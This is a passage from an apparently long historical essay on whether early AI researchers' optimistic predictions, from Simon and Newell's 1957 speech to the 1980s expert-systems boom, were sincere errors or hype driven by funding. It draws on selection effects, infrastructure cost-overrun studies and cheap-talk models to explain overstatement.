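Weizenbaum, well known since the 1960s for ELIZA, a program that imitated conversation, reviewed *The Fifth Generation* in The New York Review of Books in October 1983. He observed that the Japanese project would have had little left to do if Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had been right in 1958, when they announced that machines could already think, learn and create, and would soon handle the whole range of human problems.

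Weizenbaum told his readers that Feigenbaum had co-founded two companies that sold AI software, but he objected mainly to the book's arguments. The authors claimed to have compelling reasons besides defence for an American project but gave none. They also reported that the mathematician John von Neumann had written a long argument that computers would never be intelligent. Weizenbaum knew of no such document and asked where it was. He called the book's style "promotional rhetoric".

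Weizenbaum's own forecast was good. He expected the Japanese to build some remarkable hardware within ten years, but nothing radically ahead of American designs, and he thought full success with reasoning and understanding was very unlikely. He had no AI company, but he had a reputation as a critic of the field and had published a book criticizing it in 1976.

In an exchange of letters with Weizenbaum that December, Feigenbaum and McCorduck joked that his friends in computer science were bored with his attacks. They also said that the robot companion had been an obvious send-up, which was an awkward defence for a book meant to persuade senators. They did not answer the question about von Neumann.

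### Feigenbaum's companies

Three medical researchers who had worked on a Stanford program for planning gene-cloning experiments founded the first of the two companies, IntelliGenetics, in September 1980 to sell other biologists access to the program. Feigenbaum sat on the board. Few biologists bought access, and Roland and Shiman write that in 1983 Feigenbaum suggested selling a general tool for building expert systems instead. The company released one, the Knowledge Engineering Environment (KEE), late that year, just as it was running out of money. On Feigenbaum's advice it applied to Strategic Computing for funds, and it changed its name to IntelliCorp to sound more like a computer firm.

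Teknowledge, the other company, grew out of MYCIN, a Stanford program that diagnosed blood infections. A doctoral student had removed the medical rules and kept the part that reasoned with them, creating a tool, called a shell, that let users put in rules about another subject. Feigenbaum and a colleague, Penny Nii, tried the shell with a lung specialist and within a month had what he considered a very good program for diagnosing lung disease. MYCIN's 475 rules had taken twenty person-years. Anyone who saw this had an honest reason to expect expert systems to spread quickly, although the test was fairly easy because both programs diagnosed illness from clinical data.

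Stanford was soon mailing hundreds of copies of the shell to people who asked for it, and this looked like a business opportunity. Feigenbaum and nineteen other computer scientists, most of them connected with Stanford, put in a few thousand dollars each to start Teknowledge. The company sold consulting and training, built systems for industrial customers and raised money from large firms, including General Motors. After a dispute with Stanford over the rights to the shell, it spent $1 million writing its own version. Feigenbaum told the Computer History Museum that by the time this version came out, another company was selling a modest variation for $99.

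In 1984 DARPA invited proposals for research on expert systems and received fifty. It chose Teknowledge and IntelliCorp to build general-purpose tools. Teknowledge's contract was worth about $1.8 million over two years, and IntelliCorp received $2.8 million for other work in addition to its first contract. Feigenbaum had helped to persuade Congress to fund a programme that then paid two companies he had helped to found. This doesn't show that he wrote the book to get the contracts, and according to Roland and Shiman the two companies' proposals were the best DARPA had.

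IntelliCorp promised a tool that would make plans, consider hypothetical situations, explain its conclusions and adapt to different subjects. Researchers had worked on each of these abilities, but nobody had combined them in one program. DARPA's Strategic Computing plan already called for software largely independent of any particular use, so IntelliCorp had asked for money to build what the agency wanted, and a more cautious proposal would probably not have won funding.

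Neither company delivered the tool. Teknowledge's version came late and lacked important features, although military projects used it to build prototypes. IntelliCorp improved KEE, but its researchers worked on separate parts and never integrated them. Both firms went back to building systems for one customer at a time. Jack Schwartz, a New York University computer scientist who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, refused to extend their funding. He had argued that AI had no general principles on which to build such a tool, and that expert systems worked because of clever programming for narrow tasks.

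Feigenbaum gave different reasons. He said that Teknowledge's chief executive was good at raising money but bad at building a company, and that IntelliCorp's managers put money into products when customers needed help with large problems. Many customers also learned the method from the tools and then rewrote their systems in ordinary programming languages. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart had already argued in 1986, in a passage Garvey quotes, that it was unfair to blame managers for failing to sell a product that did not work as promised. Bad management may explain one firm's failure, but it doesn't explain why two firms with different managers both failed to build a general tool.

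### R1 and the systems sold on its reputation

Sellers of expert systems could point to one major success, R1 at the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC itself estimated that R1 saved it about $40 million a year, but it had reasons to overstate the savings. DEC's continued adoption of expert systems is better evidence that R1 worked. A textbook passage that Muehlhauser quotes reports that the company had 40 expert systems in use by 1988 and was preparing more, which would have been unlikely if R1 had failed.

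The same passage credits the chemical company DuPont with 100 systems in use, 500 in development and savings of $10 million a year. That is about $100,000 a year for each system in use, or one four-hundredth of what R1 saved. DuPont's programs were still worth having because they were cheap. A chemist at the company had decided that staff did not need $10,000 software or special computers, and could write their own rules with some training and an ordinary personal computer.

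Expert systems could save money, and DuPont showed this without buying the expensive tools that many vendors sold. But an accurate sales pitch based on R1 could still mislead other buyers, because DEC's problem suited the method unusually well. DEC sold so many combinations of parts that small mistakes were costly, and its engineers could state the rules for avoiding them. Companies whose rules were harder to state, or kept changing, often got brittle systems that were expensive to maintain.

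### The warnings of 1984

In 1984, three years before the market collapsed, Drew McDermott organised a panel at the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, where he described an "AI Winter". He spoke of "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years. He asked the speakers whether expectations were too high and how much of that was the researchers' own fault. The transcript that McDermott and colleagues published records five different answers.

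| Speaker | Position | What he expected | Where he saw the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roger Schank | Yale professor with a new software company | Large companies would turn the government against AI | Company AI groups with little training, and researchers leaving science for business |
| B. Chandrasekaran | Ohio State professor with no company | An "AI dusk", with a smaller and sturdier boom | The belief that simple methods needed only more rules and faster computers |
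| Ronald Ohlander | DARPA official who managed AI research | Many failures among companies, but steady or rising government funding | Too few skilled people |
| John McDermott | Carnegie Mellon researcher who designed R1 | Customers would learn from disappointment and stay | He doubted that expectations were dangerous |
| Mitchell Waldrop | Reporter for the journal *Science* | Sensational coverage would pass | Reporters and researchers cared about different questions |

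Schank thought the damage would spread through corporate AI groups. Firms such as Xerox, Texas Instruments and Exxon had set up such groups, but there were too few trained people to fill them, so some had hired staff who had only read a book on the subject. He expected the companies' presidents to complain to the top of the Defense Department when the groups disappointed them. He had also met a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-systems companies. The developer believed that these programs already contained everything a human specialist knew, and did not believe Schank when he said nobody could do that yet.

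An audience member asked the panel to name expert systems from the past five years that were working successfully, apart from R1, which was "fast becoming ancient history". John McDermott named several, including the Drilling Advisor, and said that he showed slides of them in his talks, but he did not know how much their owners used them or what they saved. He knew more about DEC, which had four or five other systems in use, and predicted that in a few years the list would be long enough that "we're not embarrassed". He was right about the number of systems, as DEC and DuPont soon showed. Ohlander correctly expected many companies to fail. He also said there was no chance that DARPA would again drop a programme as it had dropped speech research in the 1970s, but Schwartz began making cuts three years later.

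Schank had a company and Ohlander ran a programme that depended on confidence in AI, yet both publicly predicted failures on the panel, so not everybody with money at stake kept quiet. But their warnings may also have served their own interests. Schank blamed the AI groups inside large corporations and said that start-ups founded by AI researchers, like his, did not present the same problem. He and Chandrasekaran wanted more people to do basic research, which was their own work. Researchers who expected to spend their careers in the field had a further reason to discourage hype, because they would lose their grants in a backlash. Drew McDermott said that he wanted to prevent an AI winter by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public".

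The speakers were also talking mainly to colleagues, who could have challenged an inflated claim on the spot, as customers and members of Congress usually could not. One man from a large company told the panel that his group of four had already begun to avoid the words "AI" and "expert systems" to keep its managers from expecting too much.

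## The case that the early predictions were sincere

The speakers on the 1984 panel could warn against hype because they had watched earlier promises fail, an experience nobody had in the 1950s. The founders of AI had a new kind of machine and some surprising early results, and they told students and friends much the same things they told audiences and sponsors. If their predictions were sincere errors, the founders would have made them even with no money or attention to gain.

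### Simon and Newell's four predictions

The most famous predictions come from a speech Herbert Simon gave on 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Operations research uses mathematics to plan things like factory schedules and military supplies. Simon wrote the speech with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

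Simon and Newell began with the limits of operations research. It could deal with well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. But an executive drafting a sick-leave policy is looking for words, has only a vague goal and knows no procedure that would produce the answer. People handle such problems with heuristics, or rules of thumb, and Simon announced that computers could now do the same.

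The blog Conversable Economist, in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), reprints the evidence he offered. One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. The Logic Theorist, which Newell and Simon had written with the programmer Cliff Shaw, found proofs of theorems in logic. Other computers designed small electric motors, played a fair game of draughts and composed music. Simon warned that successful examples were "still very few". He then predicted that within ten years:

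- a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules kept computers out;
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about the characteristics of such programs.

Simon added that the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in "a visible future", which he did not date, they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. A few small programs could not support such forecasts, so they were hype whether or not Simon believed them. A computer did not beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997, thirty years after his deadline.

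The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in a letter to the journal, *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (1958). He was writing from the RAND Corporation, as Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) notes. RAND, a Californian research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, also employed Newell. Bellman jokingly advised anyone who wanted honour as a prophet to follow a "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions. An inventor can at any time refute someone who predicts that a machine will never do something, but someone who predicts that it will can usually ask for more time. Bellman also thought it irresponsible to write that machines think or create without carefully explaining those words.

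In their *Reply* (1958), Simon and Newell responded to charges that they were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. They wrote that they gave no special explanation of "think", "learn" and "create" because they meant exactly what the words mean when applied to people. In a passage quoted by Garvey, they defended the forecasts by saying that they wanted "intellectual leaders" to concern themselves with developments they judged to be only ten years away, and that they considered it responsible to give warning.

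Simon and Newell's exchange with Bellman is modest evidence that they were sincere. They could easily have retreated by saying that "think" was a figure of speech, and they refused to, although people seldom back down when a colleague attacks them in print. Bellman also worked at RAND, the same military-funded institute as Newell, and reached the opposite conclusion, so RAND's funding did not determine what its staff thought about AI.

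### The speech and ARPA's money

Garvey interprets the speech as a promise that brought in funding. He points out that the Operations Research Society had deep ties to the military and, citing the historian Paul Edwards, argues that the predictions led the new ARPA to watch AI closely and to fund Simon, Newell and others at unprecedented levels.

ARPA did not exist when Simon made his predictions, so he cannot have made them to get its money, though they could have attracted it later. He could still have been seeking money from the armed forces, which already paid for much computing research.

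Even the claim that the predictions attracted funding is doubtful, because the money came slowly. In *An Interview with John McCarthy* (Aspray, 1989), McCarthy recalled that he applied to ARPA for an AI contract only after moving to Stanford in the autumn of 1962, five years after the speech. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran ARPA's computing office, was reluctant at first, then gave him a small contract. Simon and Newell were early ARPA contractors too, but Simon recalled that the National Institute of Mental Health also supported their work on simulating thought for twenty years, starting in about 1961.

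Licklider had also published a more cautious forecast, in a 1960 paper that Muehlhauser quotes. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. Before then, he expected people and computers to work closely together for about fifteen years, though he added that this period might last "10 or 500". Licklider evidently did not accept the timetable in Simon's speech, although the speech may have made AI sound important in Washington.

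Newell was under little pressure to promote his work. In *An Interview with Allen Newell* (Norberg, 1991), he recalled that on his first day at RAND, the head of the mathematics division said he had bought all of Newell's time for the year and was giving it back to him to do something interesting. RAND itself still depended on the Air Force, but Newell did not have to make forecasts to secure his salary.

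Attention is harder to rule out as a motive. Simon had said he wanted influential people to listen. Pamela McCorduck, a science writer who later worked with Feigenbaum, knew Simon well and wondered what had driven him to "such farfetched stuff". In the "Herbert Simon" chapter of her memoir *This Could Be Important*, she described a sharply competitive man who wanted to win from behind, and she found his later explanation of the four predictions "not entirely convincing". She did not mention money. If she was right, Simon may have been sincere and also enjoyed the stir he caused.

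### Private words and a bet

Simon was at least as bold in private. According to Physics Today's *Herbert A. Simon* (2016), he told his students that he and Newell had invented "a machine that thinks" over Christmas 1955. The machine was the Logic Theorist, which was then a set of rules that people had worked through by hand. According to Cordeschi's *AI Turns Fifty* (2007), a computer first printed a proof in August 1956. Simon was therefore exaggerating, but he was speaking to students, who could not fund his work.

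Simon also sent the results to Bertrand Russell, a demanding reader. The Logic Theorist proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, which Russell had written with Alfred North Whitehead. The Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 3085* (2014) lists a letter of October 1956 in which Simon sent Russell the computer's proofs, and *BRACERS Record Detail for 80426* (2011) lists another, with two more papers, from September 1957. Simon would probably have chosen someone else if he had thought the work was weak, although he may also have hoped for praise from a famous man.

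Newell dated his belief to an afternoon in November 1954, when a visitor to RAND described a simple program that recognised patterns. He called it a "conversion experience". He walked to Shaw's office, lectured him on the idea for an hour and spent the weekend designing a system. This was three years before the speech, though Newell was describing it 37 years later. His later work supports his account. Simon wrote in the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024) that after the first programs Newell worked increasingly on their limits and inflexibility, and continued until the end of his life. He would have had little reason to spend three decades on the early programs' flaws if he had only wanted to promote them.

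In his first proposal to ARPA, McCarthy promised that within a couple of years a robot would assemble a Heathkit, a box of electronic parts that hobbyists wired and soldered together. Nobody had managed it by 1989. He told Aspray that he had expected to buy suitable mechanical arms, because arms for handling radioactive material had improved very quickly during the Second World War. He had not realised that progress stopped when the war ended. "One only recognizes the difficulties that one can immediately see," he said. The explanation is specific enough to be believable, and it fits a first proposal better than the later ones Moravec remembered, in which researchers promised more after already falling short.

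McCarthy also bet his own money on a prediction. In August 1968, at a party during a conference in Edinburgh, he lost a friendly game of chess to David Levy, the Scottish champion. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) recounts that McCarthy remarked that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years, and Levy offered to bet £500, then worth $1,250, that he was wrong. McCarthy and Donald Michie, their host, each took half the bet. According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, they lost in 1978, when Levy defeated the program CHESS 4.7 in Toronto.

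A bet is a costly signal, meaning an act too expensive to be worth doing unless the person believes the claim. The stake here was small for two professors with laboratories to run, and refusing in front of colleagues would have been embarrassing. Still, if the stakes were even, they should have accepted only if they thought a program would probably win. Their claim was also weaker than Simon's, since the Scottish champion was much easier to beat than the world champion.

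Forty-one years after the speech, the computer scientist William Rapaport asked Simon where he had published the chess forecast. In his e-mail reply (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He said he would make them again for the same reasons, and joked that some people never seem to learn. Simon was 82 and had a Nobel Prize, so he hardly needed the publicity. He also held to the idea behind the fourth prediction, insisting in letters that Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that programs which simulate thought are psychological theories, not metaphors.

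These private statements are limited as evidence because nearly all of them are about whether machines could think, and almost none are about when. Simon could have fully believed in thinking machines and still have chosen "ten years" because it would sound exciting at a banquet. The bet with Levy is the clearest private forecast with a date, but Simon and Newell had no part in it.

### Optimists with less to gain

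The British mathematician I. J. Good, a former wartime codebreaker, ran no AI laboratory and had little to gain from optimistic predictions, but he was no more cautious than people who did. Muehlhauser found four of his forecasts. If money and publicity explained the optimism, people in Good's position should have been more cautious.

| Year | What Good expected |
|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, if it came within a century |
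| 1962 | Machines tackling the hardest problems of science by 1978 |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", more probably than not, before the end of the century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years |

The first forecast works out at between 1972 and 1989. Good also expected that a sufficiently capable machine would design better ones, causing an "explosion" of progress. In 1962 he estimated the cost at about $500 million but said it could be ten times more or less. He also revised his forecast, expecting a wait of 16 years in 1962 and 24 years by 1970. Because he stated his uncertainty and changed his mind, he seems to have been trying to get the answer right. Good had some incentive to speculate, since it brings a writer attention, but he had much less at stake than the head of a laboratory.

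In the 1972 survey, 27% of the computer scientists expected human-level machines within 20 years. An individual respondent could not expect a headline or a grant for choosing an early date. But all of them worked in or near the field and may have wanted it to look promising, and Michie, who published the results, was fighting for his laboratory's funding at about that time. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. Still, the survey shows that some researchers expected early dates even when they were not making a public pitch.

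Large claims did not always bring good publicity, either. McCarthy told Aspray that IBM stopped its AI research in 1959, allegedly in part because the idea of machines as smart as people was bad for its image. The company was trying to make computers look familiar to business customers. McCarthy was repeating what others had told him, but if the story is true, a researcher at IBM would have done better to promise less.

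### How honest researchers went wrong

Chess misled several of the pioneers. Feigenbaum and McCorduck later wrote that the first researchers believed a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that they could find these principles in chess as easily as anywhere else. If so, a program that mastered chess would have revealed most of what there was to know about thinking. The pioneers might have noticed that some brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional, and that many brilliant people play chess badly.

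Early AI researchers also misread their first successes. In 1982, *Fortune* magazine called this the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that once a simple system works, people are on the way to a machine with practical intelligence. People can easily make this mistake honestly, because in much of engineering a small model that works is a good reason to build a bigger one. In AI, however, the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described could make a small program nearly useless as a guide to a large one. The Logic Theorist proved real theorems, but theorems come with exact rules and a clear test of success, which a sick-leave policy lacks.

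Some researchers thought psychologists would work out within a few years how people think, and programmers could then copy the method. Others underestimated the computing power they would need. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said an IBM 704 with more memory could possibly be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times as fast as the 704. Minsky's doubt is slight evidence that he was sincere, since someone promoting the field would probably have left it out.

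Claude Shannon, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, gave a respectable argument for bold predictions. He wrote in 1963 that forecasters are usually too conservative because they tend to assume steady progress when technology often grows exponentially. This argument worked well for computer hardware but did not help with problems that nobody yet knew how to program.

### Whether anyone could have known

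Some people saw the errors at the time. According to Cordeschi, the Cambridge computer pioneer Maurice Wilkes wrote in 1951 that imitating human behaviour would take a program able to learn any subject, which was a very distant goal. Two years later he advised caution in using the word "think" about computers. A chess player quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page read about Newell and Simon's chess program and laughed at the prediction because he "knew too much about chess".

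Shannon was doubtful, despite his faith in exponential growth. He said in 1961 that computers were still poor at pattern recognition, judgment and insight, and that these might require a different type of computer, in which no single component had a simple, describable job. This is a fair description of the neural networks in today's AI. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Laboratories, admitted at the same event that he was no expert on computers. McCarthy told him his general picture was almost completely false, and Minsky offered bets on what machines would eventually do. Pierce called them "nice bets" but asked how long they would have to wait.

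The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the fullest criticism in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND. He argued that people notice what matters in a chess position or a sentence without checking every possibility, and that the programs of the day could not do this. Early successes on simple tasks were therefore no reason to expect success on harder ones. Muehlhauser expected the report to be weak but judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He found that AI researchers had hardly answered it, and that those who did often misrepresented it.

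Dreyfus's careless writing made him easier to ignore. He often claimed that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant one programmed by the methods of the time. Other critics were worse. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that a theorem in mathematical logic ruled out machine intelligence, without explaining why it did not rule out human intelligence too. A researcher who had read Taube could in good faith have expected little from later sceptics.

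Muehlhauser guesses that if he had studied the question for less than 15 hours, mostly with the optimists, he might well have believed them. After more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, especially if he had read Dreyfus. He admits that he is judging with hindsight, and Dreyfus's report came eight years too late to correct Simon's speech. But Simon and Minsky had spent years on the subject, so by the late 1960s they had much less excuse for their optimism. Even so, an expert who ignores good criticism out of carelessness or pride may still believe what he says.

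### Exaggeration in the retelling

Part of the case against the pioneers depends on quotations that later writers have made more extreme. Muehlhauser found that people commonly exaggerate even some of the best-known examples of hype.

Simon said in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years of "any work that a man can do". He was discussing how people and machines would divide up work. He expected each to do the jobs in which it had the greatest comparative advantage, and he thought people would keep many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment, that involved rough surroundings, face-to-face service or unfamiliar problems. Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been predicting human-level AI.

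The context only partly helps Simon's case. He did predict machines with very broad abilities by 1980, though not a world without human workers, as readers who see only the famous sentence are likely to think. He introduced that sentence with the word "technologically" and then turned to economics. Comparative advantage concerns which jobs are profitable to give to machines, and people could keep some jobs even if machines were able to do all of them.

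The 1970 *Life* article is a much worse source, and Minsky denied making the forecast it attributed to him. Brad Darrach wrote in the article that Minsky had predicted "with quiet certitude" that within three to eight years a machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then educate itself and reach genius level within months. Other researchers supposedly found this a little hopeful and thought it would take fifteen years.

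Minsky wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach at Stanford, said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context and that Darrach described seeing the robot Shakey do things nobody had shown him. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

Minsky's denial also needs checking, because the forecast had become an embarrassment by the time of his later interviews. He said he had agreed with McCarthy, who thought an intelligent machine might take from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky using that line before 1981, or of McCarthy saying anything similar before 1977. Minsky may have become more cautious after 1970 and misremembered this as his earlier view. Even so, the forecast he published in his own words in 1967, "within a generation", allows far more time than three to eight years.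 The *Life* quotation is too unreliable to use as evidence of what Minsky believed or of what he was willing to say for publicity.

### What evidence is left

The best way to separate sincere from strategic claims would be to compare what a forecaster told a sponsor and a friend about the same predicted date. Drafts would also help, as they do for Strategic Computing, and a record of when each forecaster changed his mind would too. A forecaster who believes a prediction should revise it when the work goes badly, while one who is using it to win funding has a reason to wait until the grant is secure.

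Little such evidence is available for the 1950s and 1960s. Most early papers on AI contain no forecast, and Muehlhauser suspects that sceptics had less reason than optimists to write one down. Only five of the 65 published forecasts he sorted came from the earliest AI scientists before 1971. He could not find a copy of Minsky's rebuttal to *Life*.

Some private papers survive. Stanford University's libraries hold a letter by Simon (1962), *on ILLIAC Suite tape, MIT Chess Program, other*, written about halfway through the ten years his predictions covered. It deals with computer music and chess, the subjects of two of those predictions. McCarthy told Aspray in 1989 that his laboratory's old proposals to ARPA still existed, though finding them would take a lot of work, and that the agency had its own copies. A historian could use those proposals to check, year by year, whether the promises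 grew as Moravec remembered.

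## How incentives produce overstatement without lies

Money can produce hype without making anyone insincere, because it affects who gets to speak, what they are comfortable believing, and which of their words reach the public. Incentives and sincere error can therefore both explain the same hype. If a historian compared the old ARPA proposals year by year and found that their promises grew, that would not show whether the researchers believed what they wrote.

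Money or attention can lead to hype in at least five ways. Only strategic misstatement requires speakers to say something they doubt.

| Mechanism | What goes in | What comes out | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic misstatement | A private estimate and something to gain | A public claim bolder than the private estimate | Letters, drafts or bets that disagree with the public claim |
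| Motivated reasoning | Ambiguous results and a wish for good ones | A sincere belief that is too hopeful | People with a stake stay more hopeful than others who saw the same results, even in private |
| Selection effect | Many honest estimates, some too high and some too low | A winning estimate that is too optimistic | Rejected proposals that were more cautious |
| Escalation | An earlier promise and rivals for the next grant | A bigger promise | Successive proposals that promise more while results stay the same |
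| Amplification by press offices and journalists | A careful paper | A story without the doubts | Differences between the paper, the press release and the news story |

Outsiders have trouble distinguishing strategic misstatement from motivated reasoning. Suppose a program solves eight sample problems and fails on two. Its author could blame the failures on bugs or on a limit of the method. If a grant is up for renewal, bugs are the more welcome explanation, and the author may sincerely come to believe it and put it in the proposal. A more cynical colleague might write the same thing without believing it, and the sponsor would see no difference between the two proposals.

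### Ten honest teams

Funding the team with the shortest estimate can produce overstatement even when every team is honest and the teams as a group are not optimistic. Suppose a task will take 20 years and ten teams estimate how long it will take. Their errors are independent, and their estimates follow a bell curve centred on the true figure with a standard deviation of 5 years, so about two-thirds of estimates fall between 15 and 25 years. The lowest of ten such estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the true figure. The funded estimate therefore averages 20 − 1.54 × 5, or about 12.3 years, which is nearly eight years too short.

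| Number of teams | Average winning estimate | Gap from the true 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 years | 0 |
| 2 | 17.2 years | 2.8 years |
| 5 | 14.2 years | 5.8 years |
| 10 | 12.3 years | 7.7 years |
| 20 | 10.7 years | 9.3 years |
| 100 | 7.5 years | 12.5 years |

The gap grows quickly at first and then more slowly as more teams are added, and it is proportional to the size of the errors. If the standard deviation were 2 years, ten teams would produce a gap of only about 3 years. Selection therefore does the most harm in subjects where experts know least. This may partly explain why the planners of Strategic Computing forecast chips better than computer vision.

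The example assumes that the teams' mistakes are independent, but early AI researchers shared some, such as reading too much into toy programs. If a shared mistake led all ten teams to expect about 15 years when the true figure was 20, the winning estimate would average 7.3 years. Real funders also look at more than the promised date, which narrows the gap but doesn't remove it.

A funder could avoid most of the problem by averaging the estimates, since the average of ten independent estimates would typically be within a year or two of the truth. But historians usually have only the promises that won funding. They can't tell from McCarthy's proposals, for example, whether ARPA turned down more cautious applicants.

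### Error or lie in the cost of public works

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) is the best-known large-scale attempt to separate honest error from deception. It compared the final costs of 258 transport projects, worth $90 billion in total, with the estimates available when officials decided to build. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of projects. The average overrun was 28% overall, 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Estimates had not become more accurate in 70 years.

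Flyvbjerg and his co-authors reached their explanation by elimination. They argued that honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the true figure and should shrink as methods improve. They also considered self-deception among forecasters, but found it hard to believe that a whole profession could stay too hopeful for seven decades without learning. This left deliberate deception by people who wanted their projects built.

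Flyvbjerg and colleagues had some direct evidence of strategic misstatement from earlier interviews by Martin Wachs, who studied American transit planning. Planners, engineers and economists admitted to Wachs that they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's cost forecast and raised its passenger forecast for a local politician. However, Wachs studied few cases and acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues did not claim final proof.

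The main objection is that selection could produce the same pattern. *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) proves a general version of the ten-teams example. Let X be a project's true payoff and Y its predicted payoff, and suppose predictions are right on average, so the mean of Y − X is zero. If a higher predicted payoff makes a government more likely to choose a project, the mean of Y − X among the chosen projects will be above zero.

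A simulation tested how large this selection effect could be, using 461 road and rail projects that had competed for places in a Swedish investment plan. It treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added random, unbiased errors, and picked the 100 projects that then looked like the best value. Errors with a standard deviation of 30% led to average cost overruns of about 15%, and errors of 50% led to overruns of about 30%. Selection alone could produce an average overrun like the 28% in the real projects, if the original estimates were uncertain enough.

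Selection also weakens the argument that honest forecasters would have learned from their mistakes. Each forecaster may learn a great deal, but as long as estimates stay uncertain, the winners will tend to be those who happened to overrate their projects. Eliasson and Fosgerau found that stricter selection increases this bias. A sponsor who responds to broken promises by demanding more impressive proposals will get better projects on average, but the results will fall further short of the forecasts.

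Eliasson and Fosgerau said there was substantial evidence of deception, but argued that average overruns cannot prove it. Selection does not explain away what planners told Wachs.

More recent Swedish figures suggest that governments also commit themselves too early. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) followed 292 investments through the national plans of 2010 to 2022. Costs rose by an average of 28% when projects moved from early to late planning, but by only about 7% between the go-ahead and completion. Most projects' costs changed little, and a minority with very large increases raised the average. Officials hardly ever dropped a project once it was in the plan, so anyone who stood to benefit had a reason to keep the first estimate low. Eliasson works partly for the Swedish Transport Administration, which draws up the plans, and so has some interest in explanations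 other than lying.

A best-case estimate can be honest but still mislead readers who take it for the likely case. In 1987 the company building the Channel Tunnel told investors that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen costs. The tunnel cost twice the forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues regard the figure as deceptive because it described a best case in which nothing went wrong. The World Bank calls this habit the EGAP principle, for "everything goes according to plan". The forecasts behind DARPA's timelines were similar best cases.

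### How much a biased speaker can convey

Sponsors usually know that applicants want money and can allow for it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out what a listener can still learn from a speaker whose motives are known. In their model, a sender who knows something sends a message to a receiver, who must act on it. The message is cheap talk, meaning the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot check it.

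Suppose a researcher knows how ready a technology is on a scale from 0 to 100. The sponsor does not know and considers every value equally likely. The sponsor wants to set support equal to readiness, while the researcher wants it 10 points higher. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the actual support and the support they want.

The researcher cannot credibly report an exact number. If the sponsor believed such reports, a researcher with a true figure of 30 would report 40. The sponsor would expect this and stop believing them. But the researcher can credibly say whether the figure is above or below 30. The sponsor then chooses the middle of the range, which is 65 for "above" and 15 for "below". A researcher whose true figure is exactly 30 wants support of 40, which is 25 points from either choice, and so has no reason to prefer one message. With any higher figure the researcher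 does better by saying "above", and with any lower figure by saying "below". The researcher therefore tells the truth, and the sponsor can rely on the message.

The number of usable messages falls as the researcher's bias grows. If b is the bias as a fraction of the scale, the number of messages is the largest whole number N for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. On a 100-point scale, a bias of 1 point allows seven messages, 5 points allow three and 10 points allow two. At 25 points or more only one message is left, so the sponsor learns nothing. Crawford and Sobel showed that, much more generally, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof, but the theorem stands.

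In an extreme case described in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender always wants the same action, whatever the truth, so cheap talk conveys no information. A researcher who would want a grant even if the project were hopeless is in this position. But many researchers would not want to spend ten years on a hopeless project, and this interest, which they share with funders, leaves room for some honest communication.

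Cheap talk theory explains why researchers applying for funding use vague words such as "promising", which can be true and still leave out most of what the researchers know. It doesn't explain why sponsors were disappointed, because the sponsor in the model knows exactly how biased the researcher is and is not fooled on average. Real sponsors may underestimate the bias, and AI researchers themselves did not know how ready the technology was.

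### Escalation in grant applications

Moravec's account of growing promises comes from memory, but grant applications in medicine provide a written record of how applicants' language changed. In *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts* (2022), Millar, Batalo and Budgell analysed 901,717 abstracts of projects that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1985 and 2020. Two of them read examples of each adjective in use. They classed an adjective as hype if more than 30% of its uses were promotional, meaning that it could be removed or replaced with a neutral word without losing information. They found 139 such adjectives, including "novel", "critical" and "groundbreaking".

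Of the 139 promotional words studied, 130 had become more common. The share of abstracts containing at least one of them rose from 72% in 1985 to 97% in 2020. The study measured tone rather than truth, since a project described as novel may really be novel. Millar and colleagues also had no data on rejected applications, so they could not tell whether promotional words helped applicants win funding.

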